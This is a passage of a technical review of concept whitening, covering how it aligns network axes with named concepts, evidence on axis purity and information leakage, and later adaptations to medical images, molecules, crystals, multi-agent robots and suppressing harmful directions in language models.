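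Each channel in a convolutional layer produces a whole feature map, so concept whitening treats every position in the map as a separate data point. For example, a batch of 64 photographs in a layer with 512 channels and 7 by 7 feature maps provides 64 × 49 = 3,136 points, each with 512 activations. The layer whitens and rotates these points, then returns them to their original positions. Every axis therefore has its own feature map, which shows where in the photograph its activation is high.

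Updating the rotation also requires a single score for each example image. Chen and colleagues use the compromise described earlier, the average of the block maxima. The choice of score affects only which images appear in an ordinary unit's panel, but in concept whitening it also affects the direction of the axis. When they trained the "bed" axis in the 2nd layer with the mean, its top images had warm colours, but with the maximum, the images seemed to share boundaries between colours.

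### What whitening guarantees

If the layer calculates $W$ exactly, the axes are uncorrelated on the data used for the calculation, whatever the rotation and even if the concept examples are badly chosen. On other data, they are only approximately uncorrelated. The running averages come from the main dataset, so the axes may well be correlated on a collection of only airport photographs.

For convolutional layers, the guarantee of uncorrelated axes also applies to positions, not whole photographs. Suppose the first axis responds to airplanes and the second to sky, and each photograph has just two positions. In one photograph, the airplane's position has the activations (1.41, 0) and the sky's has (0, 1.41). In a second photograph, which shows neither, the positions have (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Over the four positions, each axis has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the covariance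 is 0. But the mean activations are (0.71, 0.71) for the first photograph and (−0.71, −0.71) for the second, and the maximums are (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 0). With either measure, the photographs' scores on the two axes are perfectly correlated. A panel of top images shows the highest-scoring photographs, so two whitened axes can still have very similar panels.

Uncorrelated axes can carry information about each other in other ways. Among the eight whitened photographs in the first example, every one with an activation of 2 on the first axis has an activation of 0 on the second.

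Training encourages a concept's examples to score high on its axis but doesn't guarantee that they will. The objective adds up the average scores for all the concepts, so training may lower one concept's average to raise another's. The objective also has no term for images of other things. Each axis has an average of 0 over the main dataset, so high scores for some images mean lower scores for the rest on average, but some kinds of image can still score high on an axis meant for something else.

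This is especially likely when concepts occur together. Suppose the second concept in the first example had been sky instead of beds, with a centred average of (2, 2). Whitening would move it to (1, 1), while the average airplane would still move to (2, 0). The cosine between the two averages would be 0.71, and no rotation could change it, because rotations preserve angles. The best rotation would put the average airplane at (1.90, 0.63) and the average sky at (0.63, 1.26), raising the total score from 3 to 3.16. Sky's score on the "airplane" axis would fall from 1 to 0.63 but stay positive, and airplanes' score on the "sky" axis would rise from 0 to 0.63.

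Zhou and Gerych (2026) make the same criticism of concept whitening in *ConceptBasis*. Whitening fits each axis to the average of a concept's examples, so an "airplane" axis also captures sky. Cropping the examples helps, but a rectangle around an airplane in flight still has sky in its corners. Whitening can also create a relationship between concepts that had none. If two centred averages had been at right angles, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same matrix $W$ would have given them a cosine of −0.6. Whitening removes correlations between units over the whole dataset, which doesn't necessarily remove the overlap between two chosen concepts.

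Some overlap between related concepts may also be appropriate. Kim and colleagues consider it natural that the vectors for brown hair and black hair, for example, are far from perpendicular. Chen and colleagues say that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts like airplane and sky, and suggest allowing correlations within groups of related axes.

### Is it necessary to change the network?

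For a network with fixed weights, whitening and rotation only form weighted sums of the original activations. In the first example, the score on the "airplane" axis is 0.75 times the first unit's centred activation minus 0.25 times the second's. Anyone could calculate this score from the original network without adding a layer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) similarly whitens a trained language model's activations before fitting one kind of concept vector.

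Researchers can also make concept vectors perpendicular after training. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) worked with photographs of celebrities. Beards and neckties often occur together in these photographs, and their vectors are similar. Without changing the network, the researchers refitted all the vectors at once, with a penalty for any pair that was not perpendicular. Within 300 rounds the vectors were almost or completely perpendicular, and they separated examples of their concepts nearly as well as before.

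The case for concept whitening therefore depends on what happens when training continues with the layer in place. Many networks apply a ReLU after normalisation, which sets negative values to zero on each axis separately, so the choice of axes affects what later layers receive. The earlier layers can also adapt during this training.

Zhou and Gerych provide some evidence that adapting the representation helps. They tested whether the sum of the vectors for ten attributes of a photograph could identify it among 278. With an ordinary representation, the right photograph was in the top five 57.5% of the time. Making the vectors perpendicular after training raised this to 65.7%, and training small additional networks to separate the concepts raised it to 72.8%. But those networks were trained with an explicit penalty for overlap between concepts, whereas concept whitening changes the weights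 only to improve classification, so it may not produce the same benefit.

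## Does a whitened axis carry only its own concept?

Concept whitening turns an axis towards the examples of its concept. This doesn't ensure that the axis carries everything the layer encodes about the concept, or that it carries nothing else.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review of open problems in the field, writes the ideal as an equation. For a concept $c$ and the neuron assigned to it in layer $l$,

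$$\text{Signal}(c, \text{neuron}) = \text{Signal}(c, l).$$

For example, all of the layer's information about airplanes should pass through the "airplane" neuron. According to the review, concept whitening can fully separate a few chosen concepts in this way. Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’*, a news article from the university where the researchers worked, likewise describes a single neuron controlling the information about each concept.

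A neuron could satisfy the equation and still respond to other things, such as sky. Purity is the degree to which an axis carries information only about its assigned concept. Leakage is information in a concept's representation that goes beyond the concept.

### The evidence from 2020

Chen and colleagues first checked that concept whitening barely affects accuracy. The table gives the share of Places365 photographs that each of their four networks assigned to the right scene.

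| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

These are averages over five runs, each with three randomly chosen concepts, and over different positions for the new layer. In ResNet-18, increasing the number of concepts from three to nine reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The modified networks had trained for one more pass than the originals, which may explain the small gains, but there is little sign that whitening does any harm.

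In the 16th layer of ResNet-18, the top images matched their concepts, and the axes even distinguished buses from cars. When the scene photographs didn't include a concept, similar-looking things appeared instead, such as tents on the "umbrella" axis. One example suggests that the "airplane" axis also carried information about sky. A photograph of a sunset ranked low on this axis when the whitening layer was near the start of the network, but higher when the layer was deeper. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may use skies to detect airplanes.

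They also measured how well the whitened space separates concepts. Let $d_{pq}$ be the average cosine between an image of concept $p$ and an image of concept $q$. They divided this by the similarity within each concept:

$$\frac{d_{pq}}{\sqrt{d_{pp}\,d_{qq}}}.$$

If the average cosine is 0.8 among airplanes, 0.8 among beds and 0.72 between airplanes and beds, the ratio is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9. For seven concepts in ResNet-18, the average ratio was 0.94 with batch normalisation and 0.35 with concept whitening. Another network kept batch normalisation but also learned to classify the concepts, each on its own axis. Its ratio was 0.85, so learning to recognise the concepts did little to separate their directions.

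The average cosine between different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. Given the ratios, images of the same concept must also have become less alike, with their average cosine falling from roughly 0.8 to 0.14. More seriously, rotation doesn't change the cosine between two vectors, so randomly rotating the whitened axes would leave the ratio at 0.35. The result is good evidence that whitening separates concepts, but it can't show that the "airplane" axis represents airplanes.

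Chen and colleagues used AUC, the chance that a random example of a concept scores above a random non-example. If two airplanes score 5 and 2, and three other objects score 3, 1 and 0, the airplane scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

"Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition" tested 14 of the 80 MS COCO concepts, comparing images of each concept with images of the other 79. In most layers, the whitened axes had a higher AUC than TCAV's concept vectors, the vectors from a similar method called IBD, or the best single filter in an ordinary network. In the 16th layer, the whitened axes had an AUC of 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". The comparison may have put TCAV and IBD at a disadvantage, because their classifiers had learned to separate cropped objects from whole scenes, while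 the test required them to separate cropped objects from each other.

An axis can have a perfect AUC without being pure, although Chen and colleagues call AUC a measure of purity. Suppose an image's score on an axis goes up by 7 if it contains an airplane and by 2 if it contains sky. Images with airplanes score 7 or 9 and all others score 0 or 2, so the AUC for airplanes is 1. But anyone who knows the score can also tell whether the image contains sky.

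Information about related concepts can even raise the AUC. Zhou and Gerych found that directions based on concept averages identified concepts better (AUC 0.907) than directions from their own method (0.868), which corrects for concepts that occur together. But the average-based directions overlapped more with each other.

Finally, Chen and colleagues measured how much each concept contributed to the network's answers. They shuffled the activations on one axis among the test images and compared the network's error, $e$, before and after:

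$$\text{importance} = \frac{e_{\text{shuffled}}}{e_{\text{original}}}.$$

If shuffling an axis raised the error for "airfield" from 0.2 to 0.3, the axis's importance would be 1.5. A value of 1 means that shuffling made no difference. The "airplane" axis was far more important for "airfield" than the axes of unrelated concepts were, and its importance for "bedroom" was close to 1.

Shuffling an axis gives better evidence of what the network uses than a panel of top images does, because it changes the network's activations. But it disrupts everything the axis carries. If the "airplane" axis also carries information about sky, some of its importance for "airfield" may come from that information.

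### Pale objects on blue

The top images on the 2nd layer's "airplane" axis mostly show pale objects in the middle of blue backgrounds. Chen and colleagues conclude from them that the network has learned a simple characteristic that approximates "airplane". They interpret the "bed" axis as responding to warm colours, and the "person" axis as responding to dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light.

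*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns about this kind of conclusion, noting that researchers often don't check whether a visualisation is representative of a unit's behaviour or use it to form and test hypotheses. Chen and colleagues offer two examples that go slightly beyond the top images. In the early layers, a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis, and the orange sunset ranked high on the "bed" axis. Both fit the idea that these axes respond to colour, but two illustrative photographs are a weak test of it.

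The AUC doesn't show whether an axis carries only its own concept. The "airplane" axis in the 2nd layer had an AUC of 0.818, so it ranked airplanes above other objects fairly well, but it could have done so by responding to many different features. A better test would be to change the colour of the sky in airplane photographs, or to collect photographs of white boats on blue water, and predict the activations before measuring them.

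The network's structure rules out part of the description. Each activation in the 2nd layer of ResNet-18 depends on a patch of only 19 by 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, so no activation can detect that an object is in the middle of a large background. The score for a whole photograph is an average over many small areas, so moving the airplane to a corner would hardly change it. The objects are probably in the middle because photographers put them there. The axis might respond to smooth blue patches, to edges between white and blue, or to both.

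The interpretations also depend on how the researchers reduce a feature map to one number, as with the "bed" axis. For "person", the mean produced a panel of dense textures, while the average of block maxima produced the dark backgrounds with vertical lights. The AUC was similar with both rules, at 0.714 and 0.757.

The rule affects training, so these are different axes, and each interpretation could be right about its own axis. But then the 2nd layer doesn't use a single characteristic to represent people. The panel shows what one direction responds to, and that direction depends partly on a choice unrelated to people.

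### The most important axis had no name

Chen and colleagues also tried concept whitening on 9,058 images of skin lesions, which ResNet-18 had to classify as malignant or not. Its balanced accuracy was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without, a difference too small to mean much with about 1,800 test images. They chose two concepts labeled in the collection, a patient under 20 and a lesion at least 10 mm across. Shuffling the age axis barely changed the network's error. The size axis was more important than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes.

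The most important axis, number 76, had no assigned concept. The researchers looked at its top ten images and highlighted the regions that most affected its activation. These regions seemed to follow the lesions' borders more consistently than the regions for the other axes the researchers examined. Doctors look for irregular borders when they diagnose melanoma, so it would make sense for the network to use them.

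The evidence that axis 76 represents irregular borders is a panel of images and a plausible guess, the same kind of evidence available for any unit in an ordinary network. The collection had no labels for irregular borders, so nobody could check whether the axis responded more to them than to smooth ones. This evidence is too weak to support Duke Today's report that the network seemed to have formed a concept of "irregular border" on its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors could label the borders and that a later network could have an axis for them.

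### Reading three digits from one axis

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested whether whitened axes leak information about other concepts. They trained a small network to decide whether handwritten digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. The last convolutional layer had eight channels, and they replaced its batch normalisation with concept whitening, using the original code. They assigned one axis to the concept "is a 1" and another to "is a 2", but left out the third relevant concept, "is a 3", to see where information about it would go.

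Most runs produced a high AUC for only one of the two concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues reported a run in which both AUCs were above 0.9, to show that high AUC scores alone don't establish purity. This run also passed the other checks from 2020, since its axes were less correlated than before and the cosines between concepts were lower.

They then trained a second small network to identify a concept from the feature map of just one axis. It could recognise 1s, 2s or 3s from any of the eight axes with over 95% accuracy. Always answering "no" would have been right about 83% of the time, because each digit made up about a sixth of the images. The experiment shows that a lot of leakage remained after whitening, but not whether whitening reduced it, because there was no comparison with an ordinary layer.

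One cause is that AUC uses a single number for each image, while a feature map contains many. Suppose the map for the "is a 1" axis has four values. An image of a 1 gives (4, 4, 4, 4), a 2 gives (2, 0, 0, 0) and a 3 gives (0, 0, 0, 2). The mean is 4 for the 1 and 0.5 for the other two, so it separates 1s perfectly from 2s and 3s but doesn't separate 2s from 3s. With the full map, 2s and 3s can be told apart by the position of the nonzero value.

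Later layers can use this information if they receive the whole map. In ResNet-18, another convolution follows the 16th layer, so the arrangement of the activations can affect the network's answer. But in Mahinpei and colleagues' network, the remaining steps take the maximum within small blocks and then average the results, so the final layer receives one number for each axis, much like the number that Chen and colleagues use to calculate AUC. Mahinpei and colleagues' second network therefore used information that their original classifier mostly couldn't.

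The other cause is that uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. Suppose a layer has two axes and the digits 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. Whitening and the best rotation could give these activations:

| Digit | "Is a 1" axis | "Is a 2" axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | −0.37 |
| 2 | −0.37 | 1.37 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

Each axis has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (−0.5 − 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0. Each concept has an AUC of 1 on its own axis. But on the "is a 1" axis, an activation of −0.37 always means the digit is a 2, and −1 always means it is a 3. This one number therefore identifies which of the three digits is shown, even without a feature map.

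Mahinpei and colleagues also looked at the weight the final layer gave each axis. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" are equally relevant to whether a digit is less than 4, but their axes had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Someone who took the weights as a measure of importance would conclude that the network relies on 1s far more than on 2s.

This difference may have arisen because other axes also carried information about 2s, so the network could recognize them with little use of the axis assigned to them. The hidden details of the feature maps are a less likely explanation, because the final layer doesn't receive them. The weights may also be on different scales. Whitening gives each axis the same variance over all positions in the feature maps, but the averages for whole images can still vary more on one axis than on another.

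Leakage also occurs without concept whitening. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to output two confidence values, one for whether a digit was a 4 and one for whether it was a 5, using a collection that contained neither. A second network used only these values to classify digits as odd or even, and was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The confidence values still varied with the shape of the digit, although the correct answer was always "no". Any concept score that can take many values can carry extra information in this way.

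### Airplanes and sky

Even the best rotation can mix concepts that occur together. Suppose the directions from the centre of the whitened space to the average airplane photograph and the average sky photograph are 36.9 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.8). The two concept axes have to be 90 degrees apart, so they cannot both line up with these averages.

Pointing the first axis straight at the airplanes would give them an average score of 2. Sky photographs would then average 1.2 on their own axis and 1.6 on the "airplane" axis, and the total that concept whitening maximises would be 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. It is better to divide the difference equally, so that each average is (90 − 36.9)/2 = 26.6 degrees from its own axis:

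$$2\cos 26.6^\circ = 1.79, \qquad 2\sin 26.6^\circ = 0.89.$$

Airplane photographs now average 1.79 on the "airplane" axis and 0.89 on the "sky" axis, and sky photographs do the reverse. The two concepts' averages on their own axes add up to 3.58, and no rotation can give a higher total. The best rotation therefore leaves each concept scoring half as high on the other's axis as on its own.

AUC would hardly reveal this overlap. Suppose the scores for each kind of image follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and unrelated images average 0 on the "airplane" axis. The AUC for airplanes is then about 0.90 against sky photographs and 0.994 against unrelated images. If sky is one of 79 other concepts in the test, the overall AUC is still 0.99. MS COCO's 80 kinds of object don't include sky, so the original test couldn't measure the overlap directly.

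Some overlap with other concepts would be reasonable even for a perfect "airplane" axis. If most airplanes in a collection are in the air, a photograph that shows an airplane is more likely to show sky. A fair measure of purity has to allow for such correlations between concepts.

### Comparing an axis with the true labels

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, designed a measure that makes this allowance. They train a small network to predict concept $j$ from the representation of concept $i$ and record its AUC, $\hat{\pi}_{ij}$. They then do the same starting from the true label of concept $i$, which gives $\pi_{ij}$. For $k$ concepts, the oracle impurity score is

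$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat{\pi}_{ij} - \pi_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose true labels for "airplane" predict sky with an AUC of 0.7, and labels for "sky" predict airplanes equally well. If each axis identifies its own concept perfectly but predicts the other with an AUC of 0.9, two of the four differences in AUC are 0.2 and the others are 0. The score is √0.08, or about 0.28. If each axis predicted the other concept with an AUC of only 0.7, the score would be 0, because the axes would do no better than the labels.

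To test the measure, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made artificial representations of five concepts. In the pure version, a concept's number was between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 bands and used the choice of band to encode the other four concepts. The impurity score was 4.7% for the pure version and 22.6% for the impure one, while several older measures of how well a representation separates concepts barely differed between the two.

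The researchers then tested concept whitening on synthetic data, including images of simple shapes. Whole feature maps were more impure than the single numbers that Chen and colleagues use, as the digit experiment would suggest. Even with single numbers, concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that learn without concept labels. Concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts and then base their answers on those predictions, were the purest.

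This is a poor result for concept whitening, but the score also rises when an axis fails to identify its own concept. Since Mahinpei and colleagues had trouble aligning even two axes in a small network, weak alignment may account for part of the score. The networks were also much smaller than ResNet-18, so the comparison may not hold for photographs.

Purity matters when people want to correct a network by changing its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two bottleneck models with similar accuracy and replaced some of their concept predictions with the correct values. This made the purer model more accurate and the other less accurate, presumably because changing one concept in the impure model also disturbed its information about others.

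Some newer measures use information theory. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates extra information about the other concepts from extra information about the network's task. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models, adopts the score for the task:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the correct answer $y$, and $I$ is how much that uncertainty falls when we know the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ or the true concept $c_i$. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the true "airplane" label removes 0.3 bits and the predicted one removes 0.5, the leakage is 0.2. The benchmark measures purity separately, by how much better a concept's best-matching predictor is than the second best.

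### Is the concept also somewhere else?

An axis that carries only its own concept could still leave out part of what the layer encodes about that concept. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) therefore divides the question into four measurements that apply to any set of directions, including a single axis.

| Measure | What a classifier predicts | What it uses | Ideal result |
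|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept | Its own axis | As good as with the whole layer |
| Leakage | The concept | The rest of the layer | No better than guessing |
| Purity | Another concept | The first concept's axis | No better than guessing |
| Interference | Another concept | The rest of the layer | As good as with the whole layer |

"Leakage" here means that information about a concept lies outside its axis, while the other studies use the word for extra information inside the axis. The two-axis digit example has both kinds of leakage. The "is a 1" axis identifies 2s and 3s, and the "is a 2" axis identifies 1s, so deleting the "is a 1" axis would remove no information about 1s.

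Naowarat and colleagues applied the framework to models of text and speech. In the text model BERT, an ordinary classifier found a direction that retained the available information about a person's gender, but removing that direction left much of the information behind. LEACE, a method that uses whitening, left almost none. LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the data used to fit it, but in the speech model HuBERT, much of the information remained in new data. The direction for gender revealed little about people's professions, but the directions for profession partly revealed gender.

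None of these studies applies the full framework to concept whitening. The 2020 AUC results come closest to measuring retention, but they don't show whether the other 511 axes in a layer could also identify airplanes.

In ResNet-18, some information can bypass the whitened layer. After the first layer, the convolutional layers come in pairs, and a shortcut adds each pair's input directly to its output. Chen and colleagues put concept whitening in the even-numbered layers from the 2nd to the 16th, each of which is the first in its pair. Information about airplanes can therefore take the shortcut and affect the answer without reaching the "airplane" axis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats similar bypasses in other concept models as a direct route for information to influence predictions. Even if the "airplane" axis carried all of its layer's information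 about airplanes, and nothing else, the network could still recognise an airfield partly from airplane information that bypassed the axis.

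## How has concept whitening been adapted since 2020?

The original method works best when concepts are separate, each example image shows only one of them, and the network classifies photographs. Researchers have since adapted it for cases where one of these conditions fails, but few tested their new versions for leakage.

### Concepts that contain or accompany each other

A photograph of a Fuji apple is an example of both "Fuji" and "apple", but concept whitening puts the two concepts on perpendicular axes, and whitening alone can hide their relationship. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports a test with 120 pairs of mathematical concepts in two language models, where one concept in each pair includes the other. If a pair's whitened vectors have equal lengths, the results imply a cosine of about 0.1 between them, compared with 0.02 for unrelated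 concepts. The vectors were also no better than guessing at showing which concept included the other (AUC 0.48 to 0.57).

*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* arranges concepts in a tree and adds a term to the search for the best rotation. If $m_i$ is the average whitened activation for concept $i$, and the concept has $N_i$ subtypes, the new objective is

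$$\max_Q \sum_i \left( q_i^\top m_i + \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{subtypes of } i} q_c^\top m_i \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I.$$

The first term is the original one. With three varieties of apple, the second term makes the "Fuji" axis point toward the Fuji average plus a third of the apple average. In the published pseudocode, however, the extra term uses the subtype's own images, which would give the subtype more weight without linking it to its parent.

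A second change adds a training penalty that affects the network's weights. The penalty pushes images of sibling concepts apart until they reach a set distance. It also requires an image to be closer, by a set margin, to images of a sibling concept than to images of a cousin. Suppose the margin is 1, and an image of an apple is 4 units from an image of an orange and 4.5 units from an image of a snake weed. The gap is only 0.5, so the penalty is 4 − 4.5 + 1 = 0.5.

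The researchers tested this on 9,173 farm images in 21 classes. On a two-dimensional map of the latent space, the three apple varieties formed one group, whereas ordinary concept whitening scattered them among other fruit. Rotation doesn't change the distances between images, so the grouping must come from the changes to the weights.

They still used top images to show what the axes responded to. In the fourth layer, the top five images on the "Melrose" axis were all weeds under ordinary concept whitening, whereas the new version's top images mostly matched their concepts. But this comparison covered only six concepts with five images each, even though every image was labeled and they could have calculated an AUC. The new version's accuracy was 69.49%, compared with 69.25% for ordinary concept whitening, a negligible difference when results varied by 3 or 4 points between runs. They did not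 test for leakage.

Concepts can also occur together without one containing the other. Zhou and Gerych's ConceptBasis (November 2026) estimates each concept's effect while accounting for the others. Suppose an airplane adds (2, 0) to an image's activations and sky adds (0, 2). Of ten images, four show both, one only an airplane, one only sky, and four neither. Images with airplanes average (2, 1.6) and images without them average (0, 0.4), so the difference, (2, 1.2), includes much of sky's effect. The difference for sky is (1.2, 2), and the cosine between the two differences is 0.88. Whitening these activations would lower the cosine only to 0.6.

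ConceptBasis instead uses ridge regression on all the labels at once:

$$B = \left(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n} + \alpha I\right)^{-1} \frac{Y^\top Z}{n}.$$

Here $Y$ contains the concept labels for $n$ images and $Z$ contains their activations, both with their averages subtracted. The constant $\alpha$ stabilizes the estimates for rare or strongly correlated concepts. If $\alpha$ is 0, the rows of $B$ in the example are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are the true effects.

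This requires a label for every concept on every image, so the language model Gemma 4 labelled the images for 256 concepts. Zhou and Gerych then trained small adapter networks on top of a frozen image and text model, penalizing the squared cosines between concept vectors. The table shows the effects of better estimation and of this training separately. Overlap is the root mean square of the cosines, and the last column gives results for the ten-attribute test described earlier.

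| Training of the adapters | How the vectors were estimated | Overlap | Right photograph in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Group averages | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| No penalty | Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Penalty on overlap | Group averages | 0.124 | 62.0% |
| Penalty on overlap | Joint regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Joint regression alone reduced the overlap but hardly helped identify photographs. The combination worked much better and barely affected ordinary matching of images with captions. But adapters trained directly for the ten-attribute task reached 82.2% with an overlap of 0.104, so very low overlap isn't necessary for combining concepts successfully.

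Zhou and Gerych judged the vectors by these scores, without image panels. Overlap measures one source of leakage, but they did not test whether a classifier could predict other concepts from a single coordinate. The regression also accounts only for concepts on its list, so if "sky" were missing, the "airplane" vector could still include it.

### Concepts confined to part of an image

Chen and colleagues used cropped objects as concept examples, but medical image collections often record only that a concept is present somewhere in an image, and one image may show several concepts. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) addressed this in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* by estimating where each concept appears.

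One adaptation of concept whitening first trains a separate classifier to recognise the concepts from whole-image labels. At each position in the classifier's last feature maps, it multiplies the activations by the classifier's weights for a concept and adds the results. It rescales the resulting map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only positions above a threshold, such as 0.5. The rotation step then uses only the whitened activations at those positions.

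For example, suppose a skin image has four positions. A bluish-white veil gives (4, 0) at one, irregular streaks give (0, 4) at another, and the other two give (0, 0). The average over the image is (1, 1), which supports either axis equally. With a mask for the veil, the average is (1, 0), so the "veil" axis turns in the right direction.

The method had a slightly higher AUC for diagnosis than ordinary concept whitening on two datasets, at 88.6% against 86.5% on Derm7pt and 80.5% against 79.5% on SkinCon. The Derm7pt test set had only about 124 images, so the two-point difference there is weak evidence of an improvement. Both versions had higher AUCs than six other concept-based methods, but unmodified networks had the highest, at 89.5% on Derm7pt and 80.9% on SkinCon.

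Hou and colleagues measured how well each axis detected its concept. On Derm7pt, the average AUC rose from 74.8% without masks to 77.4% with them. Random maps raised it to 75.9%, over two fifths of that gain, so the improvement does not come entirely from finding the right location. Hou and colleagues suggest that hiding random parts of an image acts as data augmentation by adding variety to the training images.

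Hou and colleagues explain a diagnosis with the activation on each axis, a sentence based on the activations, and a map of the relevant regions, instead of a panel of top images. They say that an activation can be read as the probability that the concept is present, although whitened activations would first need converting into probabilities because they average 0 and can be negative or greater than 1. They did not test for leakage. For future work, they propose relaxing the requirement that axes be perpendicular, so that correlated concepts can overlap.

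### Molecules and crystals

Concept whitening needs only a list of activations for each input, so it can work on data other than images. An early example, *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021), applied the original whitening and rotation to models of how people infer what others believe or want.

Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, adapted concept whitening to graph neural networks. These networks represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and each layer updates an atom's activations using those of its neighbours. The concepts are measurable properties of the molecule. Because a molecule has atoms instead of a grid of positions, they added two ways of reducing an axis's activations to one score, both of which select the highest-ranked atoms. They report that classification improved on several benchmarks, and use a separate attribution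 method to show which atoms matter to each concept.

Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, reused their code for crystals made of two metals and an element such as oxygen or sulphur. The first task was to identify which of three ways a crystal's layers were stacked. It used 33,520 computed structures, with three angles between atoms as the concepts. Accuracy was 84.94% with concept whitening and 85.58% with batch normalisation.

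Joseph and colleagues argue that concept whitening makes the network more robust. When they added very strong noise to the concept values, its accuracy fell to about 72%, compared with 68% for a network with batch normalisation. With half the data, the scores were 84% and 79%. But the batch-normalised network scored 82% with only 1% of the data, so its results seem to vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the amount of data. Random errors in the class labels affected both networks about equally.

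The second task was to classify compounds as non-magnetic, ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic, using nine concepts such as the number of certain electrons and the strength of magnetic coupling between atoms. Accuracy was 82.6%, but always answering "non-magnetic" might have scored nearly as well, because 73% to 91% of the compounds were non-magnetic, depending on the type of stacking.

Joseph and colleagues used maps of important atoms and $R^2$, the share of a concept's variation that an activation can predict, rather than panels of top examples. $R^2$ was about 0.6 for the electron counts and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best coupling measures. They describe it as measuring how strongly *any* dimension of the latent space follows the concept, so a high value doesn't show that the assigned axis follows it. They also found signs of overfitting for the electron counts. They did not test whether an axis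 carried information about other concepts.

### Separating named concepts from everything else

A list of named concepts rarely covers all the information a network needs for its task. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of simulated robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Some units were trained to predict named concepts, such as whether an opponent was within range. Other units, called the residual, could carry any additional information. A whitening step removed correlations among all the units, including correlations between concept units and residual units. The method used no separate rotation, because training on concept labels had already tied each concept unit to its concept.

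In games between teams of two, robots with all five types of concept and no residual won 83% of the time. Robots with three types of concept won 51% with a residual and only 23% without one, so the residual was useful when concepts were missing. Robots with no concepts won 19%. Results with a residual varied widely between training runs.

The researchers assessed the concept units by measuring their errors and overwriting their values. Forcing the "within range" unit to 1 made robots much more likely to try to tag someone. Without a residual, correcting all the concepts raised the win rate on real robots from 25% to 95%. Corrections didn't help when there was a residual, probably because the missing concepts were the opponents' positions and directions, which nobody could then correct. These tests show that the concepts affect behaviour, but not whether the residual duplicates them.

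Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested directly for this leakage in image classifiers by replacing each image's concepts with those of a randomly chosen image and leaving the residual unchanged. If the concepts contain everything the task requires and the residual doesn't duplicate them, accuracy should fall to about the level of a network with no residual. The concepts were sufficient for the bird and knee tasks below, but not for CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects and animals whose only concepts were 20 broad categories.

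| Network | Birds | Knee X-rays | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 2% | 39% | 1% |
| Residual, no attempt at separation | 75% | 67% | 59% |
| Residual, whitening | 60% | 38% | 59% |
| Residual, penalty on mutual information | 19% | 40% | 8% |

Whitening reduced leakage as well as the best alternative for knee X-rays, but it left most of it for birds and had no effect for CIFAR-100. Mutual information is zero only when two sets of variables are independent, so penalising it can also reduce relationships that don't show up as correlation. However, accuracy for birds using the network's own concept predictions was 76% with this penalty, compared with 79% with whitening. These results are the most direct evidence on whether whitening prevents leakage, although the networks learned their concepts from labels instead of by rotating axes.

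### Removing harmful directions from language models

*Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025) uses concept whitening to change a language model's answers without retraining it. The method whitens the last layer's activations for harmful answers, harmless answers to the same requests, and ordinary conversation. It then removes the average direction of ordinary conversation and uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in each of the other two groups. Finally, it applies a rotation that aligns these directions with separate axes.

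As the model produces each word, the method sets the harmful axes to zero and reverses the whitening and rotation:

$$\tilde{x} = W^{-1}Q^{-1}PQW(x - \mu) + \mu.$$

In this formula $Q$ performs the rotation, and $P$ is a matrix that zeroes the chosen axes and leaves the rest unchanged.

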